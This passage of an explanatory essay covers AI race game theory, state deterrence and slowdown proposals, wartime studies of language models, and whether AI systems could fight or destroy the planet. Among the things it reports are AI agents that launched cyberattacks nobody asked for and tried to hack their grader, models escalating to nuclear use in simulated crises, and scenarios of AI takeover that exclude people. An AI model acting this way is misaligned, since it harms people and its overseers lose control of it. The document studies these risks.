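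In the example, both teams settle at a safety level of one half. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would be if both took full precautions. If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

Under the formula, extra teams raise the risk because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins. With more rivals, each team wins less often and so has less to lose by cutting. Five teams in the same situation choose a safety level of one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Enmity determines how much a team gains by beating a rival, and halving it between the two original teams is enough to restore full safety.

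More surprisingly, the danger can rise when each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose, so it has little to lose by taking risks. In the two-team example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team still wins, but if both are weak, the winner has taken few precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 67%.

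If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, e. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

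The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest, but the second row shows that when enmity is low, full openness can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

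These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows the value of µ for real AI development. The more important question is how high e, the enmity between teams, would be. If a disaster means human extinction, most people would presumably consider a rival's success much closer to their own success than to the disaster. At an enmity of 0.1, two teams that did not know their capabilities would take full precautions even if µ were as low as 0.2. So a very dangerous race requires competitors who hate each other, who think the disaster would be survivable, or who underestimate its probability. The model excludes the last possibility by assuming that every team knows the odds, but in practice it may be the most likely of the three.

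Human players also take risks under competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it also built up a risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results, together with a model of how strategies spread, suggest that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. However, the risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how willing people are to endanger everybody else.

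### Is there a race to the bottom?

Ord's unpublished paper *AI races* uses a model with few assumptions to argue that companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very low levels of safety. A company that cuts safety to get ahead may cause a disaster, and it may still lose to its rival.

A similar effect limits the race in Armstrong and his colleagues' model. The benefit of winning is s × e, which shrinks as safety falls, because beating a rival is worth little if disaster is likely either way. The two teams in the example therefore stopped cutting safety at one half. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since a race can stop well before safety reaches zero and still leave a 50% chance of disaster.

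Ord also points out that all parties have better options than racing. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on just one part of the work, such as publishing safety research. In the two-team example, a coin toss would give each team an even chance of building the AI alone with full precautions, raising its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. After the toss, however, the loser can expect only a rival's success and has a strong reason to start again in secret. Someone would therefore have to enforce the agreement, and there may be nobody who can do that between states.

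### Choosing when a rival faces the same choice

Armstrong and his colleagues assume that all the teams have already entered the race. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether they should enter at all. He heard people at an AI safety meeting describe recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Others disagreed, so he worked out when the description fits.

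In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to both players. If neither starts, both get 0. If one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r.

With r = 3/4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start, each ends up with −1/2. With r = 1/4, both start and are better off for it, since each gets 1/2. With r = 3/2, even the player who starts loses more than they gain by it, so neither has any reason to start.

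The two risks may not add together, though. Perhaps either every such process would end humanity or none would, and we do not know which. In that case a second process adds no danger to the first, and if both players start, each gets 1 − r. With r = 3/2 there are now two stable outcomes. If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, but if your rival starts, the danger is already there and you do better by starting and collecting the benefit. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone gets the worst result.

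Conitzer thinks that the truth probably lies between these extremes. The same arithmetic covers a middle case in which two processes are one and a half times as dangerous as one:

| What happens | Risks add up | Risks half overlap | Risks overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start and both gain | r below 1/2 | r below 2/3 | r below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | r from 1/2 to 1 | r from 2/3 to 1 | never |
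| Stag Hunt | never | r from 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Neither starts | r above 1 | r above 2 | never |

The last column is the most worrying, because once a rival has started, holding back is never the better choice, however great the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment. Economists usually advise waiting before making an irreversible investment that might go badly wrong, and waiting longer the worse the possible mistake. But if the catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, whoever caused it, it doesn't affect their choice between deploying now and deploying later, so they deploy as if the risk did not exist. Conitzer's game also has a second equilibrium, in which nobody starts, and players who expect each other to hold back have no reason to leave it.

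To explain how sensible people might reach the bad equilibrium, Conitzer imagines two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one lit candle will burn down the whole house, and either neighbour living there alone would do without candles. But if each expects the other to light them, each may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours could get into this situation gradually, after years of lighting tiny candles without harm, until one day the shops sell only enormous ones. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems, so they expect everyone to do the same with recursive self-improvement.

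He does not estimate r, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to do so. We therefore can't tell from his analysis which game the AI companies are playing. The analysis does show that "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to race only under some assumptions about the danger, and that in a Stag Hunt it is a good reason only if the others really will race.

Real developers can also watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Firms with equal capability pause if they are not too far above the safe level and race if they are, presumably because going further lengthens the wait for safety research to catch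 up, while each step adds no more danger than the last. Faster safety research, a greater risk of disaster and more patience all favour pausing, but racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews recent models of this kind, hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms to keep to a slower pace. Firms that move repeatedly can use knowledge of each other's capabilities to check that the other side is still holding back. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot make a deal, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Openness about capabilities is thus likely to help if there is an agreement to verify, but may hurt otherwise.

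### Talking about a race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that questions the arms-race framing, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called an international safety treaty fanciful. He thought governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them permanently behind. He also thought any agreement would be too easy to break out of.

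Some critics believe that talk of a race helps to create one. By Conitzer's analysis, they would be right if the situation is a Stag Hunt, where the prediction that a rival will start is the reason to start, and each side's preparations confirm the other's fears. The consensus at West Point was a prediction of this sort. Such predictions would change nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

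*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes some of the likely effects. Officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit probability of losing control of AI. Opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. People can thus cite a small chance of permanent defeat to argue for speed, just as others cite a small chance of extinction to argue for caution. It is hard to say how much of the present competition comes from such talk, since AI is so profitable that companies would compete without it.

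In Armstrong and his colleagues' model with full information, the larger the leader's lead, the more cautious it can be. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a contest between the United States and China in which the United States has a lead to maintain. The difference in hardware looks large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Two sites are weak evidence of the countries' total capacity, however, and China's best openly released models are only some months behind the leading American ones. The American companies are even closer to one another, so much of the pressure to hurry comes from competition within the United States, which the US government could regulate without China's agreement.

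### What states might do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes to deal with the race through deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The paper calls its proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance of AI with preventive sabotage, as *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it.

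TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the same three authors, reverses the West Point scenario: Beijing has overtaken the American companies and is about to achieve recursive self-improvement. Washington would see an emergency and might threaten sabotage rather than give up its power, and Beijing would presumably do the same if the American companies were ahead. If each side believes the other's threat, neither can expect to gain from finishing first. In the models above, the strategy would therefore remove the reason to cut corners.

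Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that such threats are not credible, have no clear threshold for being carried out, and would make relations less stable. The lack of a clear threshold seems the most serious problem. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but AI research speeds up gradually, inside buildings that also serve ordinary customers. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting on suspicion may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Fear of a fast-growing rival has long been a cause of war. Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience.

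A later proposal uses the same threat to enforce an agreement. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction". Armstrong and his colleagues' model would predict trouble from so many well-informed competitors. The plan can work only if the threat to their computers keeps everyone to the agreed pace, so it depends even more on credible threats than the 2025 strategy does.

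The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published a different kind of strategy in September 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND argues that too much is unknown for the United States to commit itself to one course, so it should spend money now on keeping several open. The strategy, called "Freedom of Action", has four parts:

- work on AI safety and on preparing society for disruption
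- tools for seeing what AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and for verifying possible agreements
- reform of the national security agencies
- help for citizens, companies and officials in responding to AI, including emergency plans.

RAND sets out seven courses. The United States could lead and suppress everyone else, or trust markets to produce safety along the way. It could develop superintelligence jointly with China, or manage the arrival of AI through voluntary commitments and independent evaluation. It could also seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. As a last resort, it could build hardened settlements where some people might survive with control over their own lives. The best course depends on five unknowns, including whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether states can restrain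 themselves by agreement, and how close the danger is.

A government that tries to keep several options open may find that they conflict. The ability to destroy foreign AI programmes is useful for deterrence, but it would also give China a reason to refuse joint development. China also cannot easily tell whether America is trying to win or only preserving its ability to do so, particularly when the declared aim includes American geopolitical advantage. A worldwide halt is easier to verify before the knowledge and the chips have spread, so a government that waits for more information may lose that option. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also raises the question of cost. He thinks American policy resembles the course that trusts markets, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

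Another RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), gives priority to resilience rather than to winning the race or slowing it, so that the country could withstand whatever happens on the way to advanced AI. The main attraction of this strategy is that it doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but it helps only with dangers that a country can survive.

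### Attempts to slow down

In the 4 June 2026 report that gave its figures on automated research, Anthropic also called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down.

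This was an offer to stop if the others stopped, which is the sensible offer in a Stag Hunt, but it did not slow Anthropic down in the meantime. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days before the call. Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), accepts the warning but thinks Anthropic understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

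In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including an attempt to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

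He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. That step would let others check what a company is doing, which any later agreement would need, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Two days after the essay appeared, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call.

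The first agreement to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on a different subject, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. Amodei, who signed it, called it only a start.

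In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. But as The Next Web reported, the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A developer willing to slow down if its rivals did could not tell from the text whether they would.

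Nine days later, a group of prominent figures published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing toward recursive self-improvement. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI and several Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that recursive self-improvement is its competitive advantage, and of abandoning an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. The institute is not a neutral source, since two of its founders signed the statement.

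Part of the charge is hypocrisy, which is difficult to prove from Anthropic's conduct because a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still race for as long as it expected the others to, and so would one that only wanted to look responsible. The charge that Anthropic is making the race worse does not depend on its motives. In a Stag Hunt, a leading company that speeds up gives its rivals a stronger reason to do the same, whatever it says in its essays. Anthony Aguirre, one of the two founders who signed, wants Anthropic to stop at once and press for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Such a law would prevent the companies it covered from overtaking Anthropic, but an American law would not bind a Chinese developer, which was the cadets' worry.

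## Would the machines themselves go to war?

The "warring machines" in Chalmers's list could be weapons or the parties to the war. States might fight one another with AI weapons and on the advice of AI systems, or AI systems might fight one another for purposes of their own. A war between states could happen without a singularity, because much of the technology for it already exists. A war between machines would require several AI systems with conflicting aims and enough power to fight for them.

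### Fighting too fast for people

In May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, this "flash crash" began with a large sale of stock-index futures, after which high-speed trading programs traded back and forth and drove the market down further. Defense One (2015), a defence news site, published a warning that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war" in a similar way.

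The danger is especially acute in cyberspace, where attack and defence both have to be highly automated. Suppose two countries have systems that trace an intrusion and hack back. Criminals break into the first country's networks through computers in the second. The first country's system attacks those computers, the second's detects this and retaliates, and the conflict may spread to power grids before any official has read a report. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, but nobody has similar authority over two countries' armies.

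Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That would not necessarily prevent a flash war from turning nuclear. In a fictional history by the American naval officer Will Wiley and his co-authors (2018), neither China nor the United States deploys fully autonomous weapons, and each believes it is defending itself. Their leaders still authorise a limited nuclear exchange, and millions die in less than two hours. The story describes a plausible way for people to make the final decision with little control over the events that lead to it, though it is not evidence that this would happen.

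People can also stop a mistake that a machine might not. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, asks in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez whether an AI system would have made the same judgement. He thinks competition is pushing armed forces towards a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. This would not require an intelligence explosion.

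### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study how AI systems might behave in a crisis by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a country for fourteen turns. On each turn, every copy wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three situations.

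All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even when the simulation began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 had the highest escalation scores of the four models with safety training. Its score, which weights violent actions heavily, rose from 10 to 26, and about one in 500 of its actions was nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

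Those models are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

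At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In roughly 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war.

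GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and never beat another model. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a model that seems cautious in one test may be much less cautious in another.

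The rules of the game help explain the violence, because a model that uses nuclear weapons under them may simply be playing well. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a player with a large enough lead wins. Mutual destruction requires both players to choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a player who chooses it alone can still win. The players also cannot make binding agreements.

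Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked separate multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers, and asked every version of each question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's tournament.

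Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of the games would include at least one. The rest presumably comes from rules that reward escalation and from crises that build from turn to turn.

We cannot tell from either result how often a real crisis with AI advisers would turn nuclear. That would also depend on the officials who read the advice, and a model may behave differently in a game than it would if it believed the weapons were real. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same roles, so their work doesn't show whether human leaders would do better. But Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between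 the United States and China.

Simulations are better for finding out what changes a model's advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. It is more troubling that when a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might give very different advice the next time.

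### One superintelligence or several

Whether machines could fight for their own ends depends first on how many powerful ones there are. If one AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, the result might be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A faster intelligence explosion makes a singleton more likely. A singleton would have no rival to fight, but everyone's future would depend on what it valued or who controlled it. If there were several AI systems of similar strength, none could impose its aims on all the others, but they might go to war.

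Conflicting aims are not enough to explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war harms both sides, there should normally be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. A war would inflict losses of 10 on each side, whoever won, and A would win with probability 0.6. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting and B 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

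One reason they might still fight is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will want at least 50 and B at least 60, which adds up to more than 100. They cannot easily settle the disagreement by talking, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. In Fearon's example, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's army chief thought the odds were even. Japan could not explain its plan to the Russians without making it less likely to work.

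The other main reason is that a deal may be impossible to enforce. Suppose that both sides know B is growing stronger and will have a 0.9 chance of winning next year:

| | A's chance of winning | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | A's share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| Next year | 0.1 | 0 | 80 | 0 to 20 |

If the prize is something lasting, such as territory, A does better by attacking now and expecting 50 than by waiting and keeping at most 20. B would promise to let A keep 60 for good, since the remaining 40 is more than B can expect from a war this year. But A knows that B will be able to demand more next year, so A attacks, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly. Fearon points out that expecting a bad peace is enough to make A attack, even if A doesn't fear an attack by B. He thinks similar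 fears about Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that they caused the war on their own.

The problem is worse when power shifts quickly. If B's chance of winning rose only from 0.4 to 0.5, A could still keep up to 60 next year and would have no clear reason to attack now. It could still fight later if B asked for too much. With the costs in this example and a single shift in power, if A's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, no deal next year can be as good for A as war now. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

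An intelligence explosion could greatly shift the balance of power within months. AI systems or governments that expected a rival to pull ahead would have their best chance of winning a war before it did. The period just before a singleton emerged might therefore be the most dangerous.

A first-strike advantage would increase the danger of war. Suppose that in this year's dispute, striking first raised either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A would then need at least 65 to hold back and B would need at least 45, a total of 110. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's computers within seconds might give the attacker such an advantage. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept when other things go wrong.

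### Promises between machines

In Fearon's model, A and B could avoid a preventive war if a third party guaranteed their agreement, or if B gave up some of the sources of its new strength. This might be easier for machines than for states. Computing power is easier to divide than a population or a coastline, so B could transfer some of its chips to A. AI systems might also let their rivals inspect their code and test copies of them in thousands of situations, which human leaders cannot do. Two systems might also build a joint successor designed to keep their bargain, much as Good imagined the American and Russian machines connecting themselves into one.

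Each of these methods could fail. B would have to prove that the code it showed A was the code that controlled it, and that it had no hidden copies. Full inspection could also expose weaknesses that A might exploit, the problem Japan faced in 1904. During an intelligence explosion, B might soon hand over to a more capable successor, and A would have little reason to trust B's promise unless B could ensure that its successor would keep it. People face much the same unsolved problem when they try to build superintelligent machines that reliably serve human purposes.

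Machines bargaining to avoid a war would weigh only the losses they care about. If they could protect their own hardware and were indifferent to people, the deaths of billions might not deter them from fighting. Even a lasting peace between them might not protect people, because they might keep it by dividing the world's resources between themselves and leaving nothing for anyone else.

### A war over whether to build them

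Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, expects humans to fight a major war over intelligent machines before the machines can fight one themselves. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a person. "Cosmists" will want to build them as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" will oppose them for fear of extermination. "Cyborgs" will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans will treat them as enemies too. He expects the war to come late this century and kill billions.

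His argument for the war has the same structure as the example of A and B. The Terrans must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they cannot win. They will accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning and will arm themselves in advance. A promise to build only limited machines might not reassure the Terrans, because they could do little if the Cosmists broke it.

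The evidence for the forecast is weak. De Garis extrapolates his death toll from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has continued it. He also says his audiences divide roughly evenly when they vote on building artilects, which he thinks will make the conflict more bitter. But he says most people are highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people are unlikely to start killing their neighbours. Governments seem more likely than popular movements to act on the Terrans' reasoning, since they can attack a rival's data centres and some strategists already advise them to threaten such attacks.

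### Hanson's older conflicts

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) replied to Chalmers that conflicts between people and superintelligent machines would resemble those between human generations. Older and younger people compete for resources while both are alive, and the old want the young to preserve their values. The young usually end up more capable, yet in rich countries they seldom rob the old, who can live on savings the old could not defend by force. This arrangement mostly works, although crime, taxes and inflation take some of the money.

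Hanson therefore recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that people can save for a time when machines are far more capable and can pay later generations to respect their wishes. He thinks the machines would hesitate to break these contracts because doing so could undermine the contract system their own society depended on. His blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* argues more generally that people and machines should keep the peace with each other through the institutions that each group uses to keep the peace within itself.

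This might solve the problem of enforcing a deal, since the stronger side would lose something by breaking its word. It would require many machines that need to trust one another, because a singleton would have no use for contracts. The machines would also have to be unable to exclude people from the law without damaging it for themselves. Human societies have often managed such exclusion, for example by protecting citizens' property while treating slaves as property.

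The comparison with generations is also less reassuring if power shifts quickly. Parents usually have decades to pass control to children who share many of their values. Hanson himself calculates that if the next era of growth outpaces industry by as much as industry outpaced farming, the world economy could double every few months or less. People might then have very little time between the first signs that the machines were becoming stronger and the point when no court could hold the machines to a contract.

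## Could it destroy the planet, or everyone on it?

However a war or takeover began, the damage would depend on what the attacker could physically do. Breaking up the planet, ruining the biosphere and killing every human take very different amounts of energy and skill, and breaking up the planet is by far the hardest.

### Pulling the Earth apart

Gravity holds the Earth together, so taking it apart means lifting each layer of rock and metal away from everything beneath it, starting at the surface. For a sphere of even density, the total energy needed is

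U = 3GM²/5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sphere's mass and R its radius. For the Earth this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules. The Earth's core is denser than its crust, which raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or roughly everything the Sun gives off in a week.

Nuclear weapons release almost no energy by comparison. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 usable warheads at the start of 2026, with the combined explosive power of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) puts the Hiroshima bomb at 0.015 megatons, so the total is about 2,000 megatons, or 8.5 × 10¹⁸ joules. If all that energy heated the oceans evenly, they would warm by less than two millionths of a degree.

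| | Energy in joules | Multiple of the usable nuclear arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| All usable nuclear warheads | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| World energy production in 2022 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 80 |
| Heating the oceans to boiling point | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 66 million |
| Boiling the oceans away | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 420 million |
| Pulling Mercury apart | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 210 billion |
| Pulling the Earth apart | 2.5 × 10³² | 29 trillion |

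At the 2022 rate of energy production, humanity would need about 370 billion years to produce the energy in the last figure. All the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply it in 45 million years. Anyone who wanted to break up the planet within a human lifetime would therefore have to collect sunlight in space. Collectors that captured 1% of the Sun's output without losses would gather enough in about two years.

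*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) considers how a civilisation might build collectors on that scale by dismantling Mercury. According to IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*, machines would turn the first rock they removed into solar collectors, which would power the removal of more rock. The article gives an estimate of 174 years for an unhurried version.

Destroying the planet, the literal version of Chalmers's third danger, is therefore physically possible, but only for someone who already runs an industry spread across the inner solar system. Anyone that powerful could have killed everyone on Earth long before. A singularity bomb built to destroy the planet would have to create this industry first, so one aimed at a population could strike much sooner.

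### Boiling the oceans

Killing all life on Earth would be easier than destroying the planet itself, but still extremely difficult. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) asked what natural event could kill every living thing on a planet like the Earth. Their test case was the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150°C and huge doses of radiation. They concluded that the event would have to boil the oceans, because deep water shields sea creatures from radiation and those around volcanic vents do not need sunlight. Boiling the oceans would take at least 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, and probably much more, because most of the heat would go into the upper layers.

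An attacker might not have to supply all that energy if a falling asteroid provided it. But Sloan and colleagues calculate that the asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and only 19 known asteroids are that massive. Changing the speed of the smallest suitable one by a kilometre per second would take at least 100,000 times the energy of the world's usable warheads. An attacker who could wait a long time for the orbit to shift might need only a smaller push.

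Complex life on the surface is much more fragile. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs wiped out about three-quarters of all species and nearly all the larger land animals, but around 90% of bony fish species survived. Sloan and his colleagues also mention that an event might sterilise the planet by evaporating only part of the ocean, because the water vapour would trap heat and might evaporate the rest. They estimate that this could lower the energy needed about a hundredfold, but it would still be several hundred thousand times the energy of the nuclear arsenals.

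Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, expect destruction on this scale. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the most likely result of a rush to superintelligence is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources". In the book's fictional example, as The Spectator summarises it, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the heat from the machines boils the oceans.

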